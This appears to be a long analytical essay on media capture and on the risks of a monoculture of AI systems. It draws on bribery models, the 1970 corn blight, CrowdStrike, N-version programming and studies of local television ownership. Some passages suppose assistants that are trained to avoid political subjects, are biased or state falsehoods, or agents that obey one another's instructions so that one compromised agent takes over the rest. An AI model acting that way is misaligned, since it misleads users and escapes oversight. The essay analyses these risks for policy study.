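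A second newspaper solves the problem if its owner wants the programme scrapped, because each owner prints what the other would hide. If neither newspaper reports anything, readers can conclude that nobody has found anything. But the owners may prefer to merge. When proof is usually available and neither owner's politics are extreme, each newspaper adds little to what readers of the other already know, so competition keeps both prices low, and a single newspaper can earn more than the two did together. An owner may start a newspaper just to sell it to the rival. Anderson and McLaren find that if owners care mainly about profit, a ban on mergers either makes society better off or changes nothing.

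Readers are protected here because the owners have opposing aims. If both owners wanted to keep the programme, their newspapers would hide the same results. AI developers disagree about many things, but they presumably share an interest in light regulation of AI, so competition between them may be a poor safeguard on that subject.

### Many products, one model

In the bribery model, n is the number of owners who can each decide to publish. If eight news apps take their answers from one AI model, an incumbent may need to pay only the model's owner. That would cut the price in the first table from $16 million to $2 million. The effective n may be somewhat higher than one if the apps search the web themselves and can show users a story that the model leaves out.

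A model owner's attention share should also include rival assistants that run on its models. Suppose voters get a third of their political information from AI assistants, and one assistant supplies 80% of that third. Its attention share is 27% and its power index is 36%. If its owner also supplies the models behind the rival assistants, the owner's attention share is one third and its power index is 50%.

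Assistants may also reduce the number of news sources a person has. Prat treats news aggregators such as Google News as sources in their own right, because an aggregator's owner could change its algorithm to favour certain stories. By that reasoning, someone whose assistant summarises ten newspapers has one source, unless they also read the newspapers.

AI might make capture cheaper in another way. *Silence the Media or the Story?* (Louis-Sidois and Mougin, 2020) distinguishes between influencing what journalists investigate and paying to suppress a finished story. The owner of an AI model could do something like the first by training it to avoid a subject. That one change would also cover stories nobody has written yet, so a government wouldn't have to negotiate over each scandal.

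### Bribes and commands

Besley and Prat call the capture in their model "noncoercive" because outlets can refuse the money. Censorship and libel law enter the model separately, by lowering the chance that the press gets proof it can print. This chance is the same for every outlet. In the earlier example, a law that cut it from 60% to 10% would reduce the share of incumbents that voters remove from 30% to 5%, whether there were three outlets or 300.

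Competition therefore protects much better against bribes than against commands. A government has to bribe every supplier, but it can bind them all with one law or licence condition. Threats are also cheaper than bribes, because a government never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that even the strictest limits on ownership cannot stop a sufficiently powerful autocrat from capturing the media.

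Having many suppliers still helps a little against government orders, because one of them may challenge an order in court or leak it. But small companies may not be able to afford a legal fight, and a dominant developer might resist longer than any of them. Suppliers under different governments probably offer better protection, since a law in one country doesn't bind a developer in another. Open-weight models help too, because a government can't easily change copies that people have on their computers.

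### Answers that rivals cannot see

Bribery is expensive in the model because an honest outlet takes customers from the silent ones. Newspapers can win readers this way because anyone can compare front pages, but an AI assistant answers one person at a time. Someone who gets a bland answer about a minister has no way of knowing that a rival assistant would have mentioned a corruption inquiry, so the rival gains few customers by being honest. This makes v small, and the total price nτv could be affordable even when n is large.

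Private answers also make omissions harder to suspect. In Anderson and McLaren's model, readers notice when a newspaper prints nothing about an issue, and they buy both newspapers if there are two. An assistant nearly always gives some answer, and many people use only one assistant. Assistants can also state falsehoods, which newspapers in these models cannot. Researchers can compare several assistants' answers to the same political questions, but the comparison is less informative when an assistant adapts its answers to what it knows about each user.

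## Historical cases: uniform crops and uniform software

Researchers can use mathematical models to identify when shared error is dangerous, but not how often a monoculture fails in practice, how much damage the failure does or how quickly people repair the damage. Farmers and software companies have depended on monocultures for decades, and some of the failures are well documented.

### The corn blight of 1970

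Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines. Corn plants can fertilise themselves, so workers used to pull the pollen-producing tassels off every plant in one of the two lines. From the early 1960s, companies saved this labour by using plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and in these plants it carries a gene that prevents them from making viable pollen. Breeders knew of several kinds of male sterility, but according to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, the Texas kind became popular because it kept working in hot weather.

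Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of American corn contained this cytoplasm by 1970. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that the gene also made the plants more susceptible to one race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. Breeders didn't know this when they adopted it. The disease had been minor in the United States, but in 1969 this new race, called race T, damaged scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa.

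In the spring of 1970 the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker wrote that American corn breeders used many different inbred lines, but that the cytoplasm of the crop was "essentially uniform". A farmer who switched to another company's hybrid would probably have bought seed with the same weakness. When Hooker wrote, it was already too late to change the seed for that year.

Race T spread through the southeastern states between late February and June. Wind carried its spores north into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Some fields lost nearly their whole crop.

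The national loss was much smaller. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or 15%, short of the government's July forecast of 4.8 billion. Bauer notes that drought caused part of the shortfall. *Mapping the 1970 corn blight* (2012), on the crop diversity blog agro.biodiver.se, compared each county's harvest with its trend over the previous 20 years and also found a national shortfall of about 15%. Shike puts the loss at 25%, which is far above the other estimates but matches one official's estimate for Illinois alone.

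A loss of 15% is large but not unique. In *Blight is right* (2012), a debate on the same blog, a plant scientist recalled that nobody could find the blight year when shown a graph of American corn yields without the dates. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 reduced yields more. The blog's author replied that national averages hide severe local losses, and that an epidemic which starts in a few places can grow in a way a drought can't.

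Recovery was quick, partly because of the weather. Seed companies went back to pulling tassels, but for 1971 they had enough resistant seed for only half the crop. MacDonald, Bauer and colleagues tracked the disease that summer with aircraft and field inspectors in seven states. *Results of the 1971 Corn Blight Watch Experiment* (1972) reports that about 55% of the corn acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infections, yet yields were the highest on record. Farmers in the worst-hit areas had planted more of the resistant seed, but MacDonald and colleagues give most of the credit to cool, dry weather in July and August. They judge that the blight would have been at least as bad as in 1970 if the summer had been warmer and wetter. By the 1972 planting season, race T was no longer a problem.

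### A mistake or bad luck?

In *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, Bruns (2017) draws the usual lesson from the blight, that seed producers should never again make a crop so uniform. Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, reject the textbook story of a catastrophic mistake. They put the loss at about 16% of the crop, worth roughly $8 billion today, but describe the epidemic as the unlucky result of a technical advance meant to make seed production more efficient. They also credit publicly funded researchers with ending it quickly.

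Seed companies could not have known about race T when they adopted the Texas cytoplasm, but they had a warning before 1970. In the University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls seeing seed fields in 1968 where a different fungus had badly damaged plants with Texas cytoplasm and barely touched those without it. He and a colleague then planted lines that were identical except for the cytoplasm, and only those with the Texas type were susceptible. When Worf suggested at a meeting that seed producers return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, the trade's main distributor of inbred seed berated him in front of the audience. Worf wrote this account more than 50 years later, and it concerns another disease, but it suggests that the 1970 epidemic was not only bad luck.

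The companies also had little reason to act alone. Seed sold for about $20 a bag with thin profit margins, and a company that went back to pulling tassels would have had higher costs than its rivals. The Texas cytoplasm saved seed companies money, and perhaps their customers too through lower prices, but farmers and everyone who bought corn bore the risk. The hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model face a similar problem, since each gains by using the shared algorithm even when all of them would do better without it.

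A public agency that chooses an AI system is in much the same position. It can see the price and accuracy of each system, and it gains by picking the best one. It doesn't bear the extra risk that the country faces when every other agency picks the same one.

Some uniformity is worth its risk. The National Research Council reports that breeding raised American corn yields by about 3% a year. Breeders get such steady gains largely by crossing a few proven lines, which also makes crops more alike. But the uniform cytoplasm that failed in 1970 made seed cheaper without improving the plants. Companies could have kept several kinds of cytoplasm and lost only some of the savings on labour.

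Variety protects a population from a threat only if its members differ in their susceptibility to it. American chestnut trees were genetically diverse, but a fungus nearly wiped them out because they were all susceptible to it. The National Research Council calls such cases unusual. Similarly, two AI assistants may differ in price, tone and design, but if both learned from the same false documents about a candidate, those differences won't help a voter spot the falsehoods by comparing their answers.

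### Microsoft's dominance as a security risk

Geer, Pfleeger and five other security experts (2003) applied the farming argument to computers in *CyberInsecurity*. Microsoft's Windows then accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States, and they argued that this dominance threatened national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association published the report, having earlier raised the same concern in the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

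Geer and colleagues' main argument concerns worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm has to exploit a flaw in each machine it infects. When nearly all machines have the same flaws, the worm's author needs to find only one for the worm to spread among them. Geer and colleagues also point out that identical spare machines are no defence. A hospital with a backup server can survive a broken disk because both servers' disks are unlikely to fail on the same day, but a worm that infects the main server will infect an identical backup too.

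They also argued that Microsoft's commercial strategy made the problem worse. The company tied its applications closely to its operating system, which made it hard for customers to leave and made the software more complex, and so more likely to have flaws. They feared that Microsoft would then use security as a reason to restrict its customers further.

According to CRN's *Security Guru*, the security firm @stake, which had Microsoft as a major client, dismissed Geer soon after the report came out. Whatever the firm's reasons, experts who work for a dominant company's suppliers or customers take a risk when they criticise it.

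Bruce Schneier, another of the seven, still considered monocultures dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but he found three flaws in the original argument. First, computers with the same operating system differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Second, diversity costs money because an organisation with two operating systems needs staff who know both. One system that experts have secured is also safer than two that they haven't. Third, two or three products provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that South American farmers grow.

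An AI model that runs on its owner's servers may resemble a uniform corn crop more closely than Windows did, because millions of people use copies of the same model behind the same filters, and an update can reach all the copies on the same day. Users' conversations and connected accounts still differ, which may make some attacks less reliable.

### Which attacks diversity stops

The US Air Force decided to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop that examined the plan. The workshop concluded that whether uniform software was safer depended on the kind of attack.

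| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of a monoculture |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | Mistakes in how someone set up the machine | Helps, because experts can set up one version carefully |
| Technology attack | Flaws in the software itself | Harms, because every machine has the same flaws |
| Trust attack | Machines that trust one another too readily | Helps somewhat, because diversity gives the attacker more ways in |

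The workshop's participants believed that configuration attacks were the most common kind at the time, although they had no data to confirm it. They therefore supported the Air Force's plan but warned that attackers would turn to the other two kinds once the easy targets were gone.

The clearest case in which diversity can backfire is an attack that exploits trust between systems. Suppose five government departments use AI agents, and each system has a 10% chance of being compromised in a year. If all five departments use the same system, the chance that all five are compromised is 10%. If they use five different systems with unrelated flaws, the chance that all five are compromised separately is only 0.001%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 41%. Now suppose the agents accept one another's instructions without checking them. An attacker who controls one agent can then control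 them all, so diversity raises the chance of total failure from 10% to 41%. Competing systems are safer only if a failure in one does not spread to the others.

Birman and Schneider also describe a way to get some diversity from a single supplier. Software can randomize its layout in memory each time it starts, so an attack designed for one copy usually fails on another. Microsoft had already built this into Windows Vista. The method often turns a break-in into a crash, which is a poor result for a system that has to keep running. The method also depends entirely on the supplier, so it offers no protection against a supplier that misuses its position.

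### CrowdStrike and PHP

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike caused one of the worst software failures of recent years, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside the operating system so that it can detect intruders. The update was a small file of new detection rules for Windows customers. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the program was written to read 21 inputs but received only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it went outside its permitted memory and crashed Windows.

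Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. But these included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres, which were all disrupted at once. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Market share was a poor measure of the danger because the program ran on a small share of all computers but a large share of the important ones. An AI system could pose a similar danger if few citizens used it but most courts or election offices did.

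CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed did so again whenever they started and couldn't download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 97% of the affected Windows installations were working again six days later. The company then began sending such files to a few customers first, which limits the damage from a bad update without requiring a second supplier.

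Attackers could do similar damage through a flaw in software that many websites share. The programming language PHP, for example, runs an estimated 70% of websites. If word of a critical flaw in PHP leaked before a fix was ready, attackers could threaten a large part of the web at once, including news sites the public relies on. But a single fix would protect every site that installed it. If websites used ten languages equally, each flaw would threaten fewer sites, but researchers would have to check ten languages for flaws.

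### Programs that fail together

The case for competing systems depends on the assumption that separate teams make different mistakes. Engineers once relied on this assumption for safety in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program independently and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control part of its wings.

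Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in a 1984 experiment, which they described in full in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

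Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But the failures clustered. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if the failures had been independent, and in some cases eight programs failed on the same input.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students blamed careless programming methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that a NASA experiment that used 20 programs and a stricter method also found that failures were not independent. They add that programs with different mistakes could still fail on the same input, because some inputs were harder to handle correctly. When they asked their student programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

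Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed about 700 times in a million cases on average, while a group of three that voted failed about 40 times, which made the system about 17 times more reliable. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed between one and two times, an improvement of several hundred times. The variance formula implies a similar result for averaged scores.

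AI systems show the same pattern. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 programs in each of three languages.

| Programs | Expected joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1984) | 127 | 1,255 |
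| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

*A joint failure is an input, out of a million, on which at least two programs fail.*

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they still did so about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The totals are almost the same in all three languages, so the same difficult inputs were probably responsible. Some of these failures may come from the specification, which every team shared. According to The Shape of Code, no known published study separates this cause from the others. The distinction matters for AI in government because a badly drafted benefits law could lead five competing systems to refuse the same claimants, and adding a sixth supplier would not help.

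### The limits of the analogy

A dominant AI system that runs on central servers is easier to repair than a corn crop, because its owner can replace the model for everyone within hours. Farmers had to wait for another growing season, and CrowdStrike's customers had to repair computers by hand. If several competing AI systems shared a fault, each owner would have to find and fix it. Open-weight models are more like PHP, since each person who runs a copy has to install the correction. Even a quick repair doesn't undo earlier damage, such as voters missing a registration deadline because an assistant gave them the wrong date.

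AI also faces more capable opponents than corn did. The corn monoculture lasted about a decade before race T of the fungus, which evolved without a plan, reached the Corn Belt. People who want to manipulate an AI system can deliberately search for its weaknesses, use other AI systems to help, and keep what they find secret until an election.

The analogy is weakest for political bias. Farmers could see the lesions on their corn, and CrowdStrike's customers could see that their computers had stopped. The companies responsible also had a strong incentive to fix the problem because they were losing customers. An AI system that consistently favours one party would go on working normally, and its owner might regard the bias as correct or deny that it exists. Central control makes repair fast only if the owner wants it, and an owner who doesn't can leave the fault in place for everyone.

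## Natural experiments: who owns the news

Researchers can't give one country a single AI system and another country five, then compare their elections. They can make a similar comparison with the news, because newspapers and television stations open, close and change owners. Such a change is a natural experiment if it affects the news some people get but not the news otherwise similar people get. The best-studied examples come from American local television. Receipts kept by the man who paid the bribes in Peru are the most direct evidence of media capture.

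### Bribe prices in Peru

In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief of President Alberto Fujimori, bribed Peru's judges, politicians and media owners. He made many of them sign contracts and receipts, and he filmed their meetings so that he had proof against anyone who turned on him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare how much he paid each group between 1998 and 2000.

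| Who took the money | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is a rough guess because many of their receipts are missing. Still, a television owner typically received about 100 times as much as a judge or politician. Television owners were richer to begin with, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains the whole gap. The channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

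Their main explanation matches Besley and Prat's bribery model. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten more votes and could choose among 69 opposition members. Three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could expose him, so each owner could hold out for a larger bribe.

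Under its contract, Channel 2 received $500,000 a month, let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired, and promised to broadcast nothing about election candidates without his written approval. All five private broadcasters and one of the two cable services took money or favours. The other cable service, Channel N, did not, and it had only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners valued its reputation. Montesinos may have been unable to buy Channel N, or he may have thought it too small to matter. On one tape he dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and said he worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

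In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another politician to change sides. Channel N showed it over and over. The bribed channels then broadcast it as well, despite Montesinos's threats, and the government collapsed.

One independent outlet was not enough, though. Channel N had been doing investigative journalism while the government stayed in power, and even with a tape that was almost impossible to explain away, it needed the larger channels to join in. McMillan and Zoido argue that television is powerful because it creates common knowledge. Viewers learn about a crime and also learn that everyone else knows about it, so they can expect others to join them if they protest. A channel with a small audience can't create common knowledge alone.

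Montesinos could also use force. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, later said he had refused a $19 million bribe. After his channel investigated the intelligence service and Montesinos's income, the government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. This led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives. Bribery drew less attention, which may be why Montesinos used force against only one channel.

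### Press concentration and time in office

Peru is a single case, but a similar pattern appears across countries. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Andrea Prat compares how long each country's most senior elected politician stays in power. The average is about five years where the five largest newspapers have less than 75% of the audience, and over ten years where they have more.

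This is only a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. A leader who stays in office longer has more time to close hostile newspapers or help friends buy them. Small or poor countries may also have few newspapers and weak courts for the same reasons. The bribery model predicts this pattern, but it could appear even if press concentration did nothing to keep leaders in power.

Some politicians own news outlets themselves, so they don't have to bribe an owner. *Who Controls the Votes?* (Kurczy, 2018) describes a 2017 survey of 72,000 people in 36 countries that Prat and Patrick Kennedy analysed. In their analysis, the most powerful media owner in the Czech Republic was Andrej Babiš, who had just become prime minister, and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi ranked second in Italy.

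In every country, at least one organisation had an attention share of 8% or more. Prat was more concerned about people who get all their news from very few sources. Among wealthy countries, the United States had the most unequal access to information. National averages can therefore hide people who depend on a single source, and someone who uses only one AI assistant might be in the same position.

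### What new owners do to local television

Most American television markets have three or four stations that produce local news, usually affiliates of ABC, CBS, Fox or NBC. The networks supply national programmes, but each station's owner decides what goes into the local news. Over the past two decades, large groups have bought hundreds of these stations. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) studied Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, the three largest groups at the time.

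Two members of the team had already studied one purchase by Sinclair in detail. Sinclair has a conservative reputation and requires its stations to broadcast centrally produced segments. In September 2017 it bought 14 stations, ten of which had their own news programmes. The researchers compared transcripts from these stations before and after the sale with transcripts from rival stations in the same markets. The rivals served the same viewers and covered the same events, so the change of owner probably caused any new difference.

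The stations Sinclair bought increased national politics' share of airtime by about three percentage points, or roughly 25%, mostly by cutting local politics. The researchers also compared the stations' phrases with those that Republicans and Democrats use in Congress, and found that the stations' language moved to the right. The shift was about one standard deviation of the slant across American stations, enough to move a station from the middle of the range to the right of about five sixths of the others.

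Ratings fell slightly after the sale, by too little to distinguish from chance, so Sinclair was probably not just giving its audience what it wanted. The data end four months after the sale, so they can't show whether viewers left later. The change suited Sinclair's budget as well as its politics, because a station group can make one national segment and show it on every station, whereas a report on a city council is useful in only one market.

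In the larger study, Martin and colleagues examined whether any big owner would do the same. The study covers 216 acquisitions between 2010 and 2020, with transcripts from about 650 stations for 2013 to 2019. They again compared each station with its local rivals before and after it was acquired.

| New owner | Stations bought | Local places named per newscast | Mentions of mayors | Advertising time |
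|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | 63 | Down 1.6, or about 10% | Down 33% | Up 6.4% |
| Nexstar | 78 | Up 1.2, or about 8% | Up 35% | Up 4.3% |
| Gray | 75 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Size alone does not determine what an owner does with the news. Sinclair and Nexstar were similar in size and both added advertisements, but Sinclair cut local coverage while Nexstar increased it. Sinclair's cuts grew over time, reaching about 25% by the third year. Martin and colleagues suggest that Nexstar used local news to attract viewers who would tolerate more advertising.

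Viewers hardly reacted to any of this. Sinclair's ratings did not measurably fall, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 3%. Nexstar may have gained a few viewers, but the evidence is weak. The bribery model assumes that silent outlets lose customers to honest ones. If viewers don't leave when the news gets worse, an owner can change it at little cost.

### Why voters knew as much as before

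Martin and colleagues then looked at a survey that asks tens of thousands of Americans each election cycle about their member of Congress. After one of the three groups entered a market, people there were no less likely to have heard of their representative, have an opinion of that person's work or have a preference in the next election.

Martin and colleagues show that people do learn about politics from local television, so a lack of learning is not the reason. The borders of television markets rarely match those of congressional districts, and stations report more on a representative whose district contains many of their viewers. Two people with the same representative can therefore see very different amounts of coverage. Those in the better-covered part of a district were about three percentage points less likely to say they had never heard of their representative, and almost eight points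 less likely to have no opinion of the representative's work.

Their preferred explanation is that rival stations remained. Where market and district borders match poorly, every station in the market neglects the representative, but an acquisition usually changes only one station in four, because federal rules generally bar a company from owning two of the top four in the same market.

Under this explanation, Sinclair's viewers may well have learned less without the survey detecting it. Suppose each of four stations has a quarter of the viewers, and a Sinclair purchase reduces its viewers' knowledge as much as badly fitting borders reduce everyone's. The share of people across the market who had never heard of their representative would rise by 0.75 percentage points, but the survey can rule out only increases of 0.9 points or more. Martin and colleagues warn regulators not to treat the result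 as a reason to relax ownership rules.

### Fewer crime stories, fewer solved crimes

Competition did not protect everything. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2021) studies how policing changed after Sinclair bought stations. It measures the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes for which the police charge someone or identify an offender they cannot arrest.

Mastrorocco and Ornaghi had to separate the effect of losing local news from that of Sinclair's conservative slant, which could affect policing by itself. The slant reaches every town in a television market because they all receive the same broadcasts, but only towns that used to appear in the news can lose coverage. The researchers therefore compared towns that had often been in the news with towns that rarely had, before and after Sinclair arrived.

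Frequently covered towns became about a quarter less likely to appear in a crime story, relative to the others. Their clearance rate for violent crime fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 7.5% of the average. Mastrorocco and Ornaghi conclude that crime became less of a public concern, so the police felt less pressure to solve it. People also searched Google less often for words related to crime and the police. The clearance rate for property crime showed no similar drop, which fits this explanation because 91% of local crime stories were about violence.

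Other stations in the same markets did not change their crime coverage, so they neither copied Sinclair nor filled the gap. A change at one station in four was apparently enough to affect the police. Public pressure may depend more on the number of stories than on whether a determined viewer can find the facts somewhere. The effect shrank after the first year, perhaps because viewers learned to correct for what Sinclair left out. The finding also covers only one owner, and a group that adds local news, like Nexstar, might have the opposite effect.

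### Nexstar, Tegna and the end of the national cap

In 2026, American regulators and courts had to decide how much of local television one company may own. Federal authorities approved Nexstar's purchase of a rival group, Tegna. According to NPR (WYSU, 2026), the combined company has 265 stations and reaches 80% of US households. Nexstar says it owns only 15% of local stations.

The number of markets where the two companies overlap is more informative than either figure, because Martin and colleagues' results suggest that the main danger comes from owning several stations in the same market. The companies overlap in 31 markets, where Nexstar could control two or three of the main channels. In April, a federal judge in California blocked the companies from integrating. According to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Preventing Nexstar Tegna Merger Integration*, the judge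 found that the merger would probably make local news worse, citing academic studies and Nexstar's habit of combining newsrooms where it owns more than one major station.

This is compatible with the finding that Nexstar increases local coverage, because the rules at the time mostly limited Nexstar to one major station per market, where it had rivals to distinguish itself from. A company that owns two of a market's four major stations has less reason to make them compete with each other and can save money by having one newsroom serve both.

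The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has voted to abolish the rule that no company's stations may reach more than 39% of the national audience. From January 11, 2027, it will instead judge each merger separately. Congress set the 39% limit in 2004, partly to protect diversity of viewpoints (Manfredi, *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, 2026). Critics say that the agency has no authority to lift the cap. The FCC replies in the Federal Register (2026) that its power to modify its rules includes the power to change them again.

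Case-by-case review could allow harmless deals and stop harmful ones. But it also lets the government grant or withhold a favour each time a station group wants to grow. In the bribery model, a government can reward an owner's silence with policies that help the owner's business, so this discretion could make capture easier even if no official ever mentions the news.

The Nexstar case is still open, with a full trial set for July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*). A federal appeals court heard arguments about the injunction on November 17 (Jacobson 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). Thirteen states now lead the challenge.

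### When more outlets do harm

Studies of newspapers give mixed evidence on whether more outlets reduce any risks of concentration. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) examined American daily newspapers that opened or closed between 1869 and 2004, focusing on the years before 1929. One more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first newspaper in a market, while a second or third added much less. Partisan newspapers had no measurable effect on how many votes each party received.

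Julia Cagé (2020), in *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation*, compared French counties where a local newspaper opened between 1944 and 2014 with similar counties where none did. After a newspaper opened, the average newsroom had fewer journalists, newspapers published fewer articles and less serious news, and turnout in local elections fell.

The two results are compatible because the first newspaper in a town brings news to people who had none, while a later one may mainly take readers from its rival. An investigation costs the same whether 10,000 or 100,000 people read it, so two newspapers that split the same readers can each afford fewer investigations. In France, the harm was greatest where residents were most alike, presumably because the newspapers were competing for the same readers.

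AI developers also have high fixed costs, and a small developer may have little money for checking its model's answers on politics. But AI developers sell to the whole world, and the largest spend billions of dollars on training, so a few large competitors could probably all afford to check those answers carefully. Cagé's result is therefore a better argument against having dozens of small developers than against having four or five large ones.

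Competition can also divide voters. People watch a cable channel more when it has a low channel number, and local cable companies gave Fox News different numbers for reasons that had little to do with local politics. In *Bias in Cable News*, Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) used the resulting differences in viewing to estimate how much the channel changed votes. Kurczy reports that they found Fox News added 3.59 percentage points to the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008.

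They also modelled how viewers choose among channels. People tend to watch a channel close to their own views, and the channel then moves them further in that direction. When both conservative and liberal channels are available, the views of their audiences grow further apart. In their model, this process accounts for much of the growth in American polarisation. Several AI assistants with different politics could have the same effect if people picked the one that agreed with them.

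The Fox News estimates are also evidence against concentration. One channel with a minority of the audience moved the national vote by several points. If it had been the only news channel, it would presumably have persuaded more people, and no rival would have persuaded anyone the other way. A dominant source that tried to be neutral might reduce polarisation, but voters would have to rely on its owner to keep it neutral.

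### From television to AI assistants

The weak response from viewers is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Martin and colleagues suggest that people kept watching because the presenters, the channel and the schedule stayed the same after a sale. An AI company can likewise change how its model handles a subject without changing the product's name or appearance. Some users uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI signed a defence contract, but the contract was public news, so their reaction doesn't show that users would notice a gradual change in the answers.

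Who the owner is probably matters for AI too. Nationally, Nexstar's extra local coverage roughly made up for Sinclair's cuts, but when one AI system is dominant, its owner's policy reaches almost everyone and nothing offsets it. The reassuring result about political knowledge comes from markets where one source in four changed, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot market in which ChatGPT has more than four fifths of the sessions.

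Sinclair's financial reason for dropping local news applies less well to AI, because a model can answer a question about a town council as cheaply as one about Congress, provided that someone has reported on the council. The policing result also applies poorly to an assistant that only answers questions, because crime news puts pressure on the police by reaching people who never asked about crime. It would be more relevant to a personal agent that chooses what news its owner reads.

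An independent AI assistant might do less good than Channel N did, because Channel N's viewers all saw the same tape and knew that others were watching. Someone who learns about a bribe in a private conversation with an assistant doesn't know how many others have heard. A broadcaster, newspaper or social network would still have to make the news common knowledge, so a country with many competing assistants would still depend on who owned its media.

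## Measurements: how alike competing AI models are

Five competing AI systems protect a country better than one if they fail in different ways. If they make the same mistakes, citizens who compare their answers get little more than one judgment. Researchers can measure how similar the systems are by asking many models the same questions and comparing their errors.

### Shared mistakes on exam questions

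One simple measure of how alike two models are is how often they choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. Suppose both models failed the same 90 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would match on about 30.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two large sets of public test results. In the first, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, which would be 54 of the 90 questions in the example. In the second, 349 models answered about 12,000 harder questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

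Models matched more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or were more accurate. In the first set, sharing a company raised the rate by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched over 13 points more often. In the second set, the effects were about 7 points for company and 5 for accuracy. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but users are less likely to catch the remaining ones by asking a second model.

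### A simulated hiring market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés against job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 employers used a random mix of models, about 20% got none, compared with fewer than 1% if the employers had chosen independently and at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

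The results changed when each employer had one job to fill and could move on to other candidates. Employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all employers used one model, and multiplied it by about seven when employers chose models at random.

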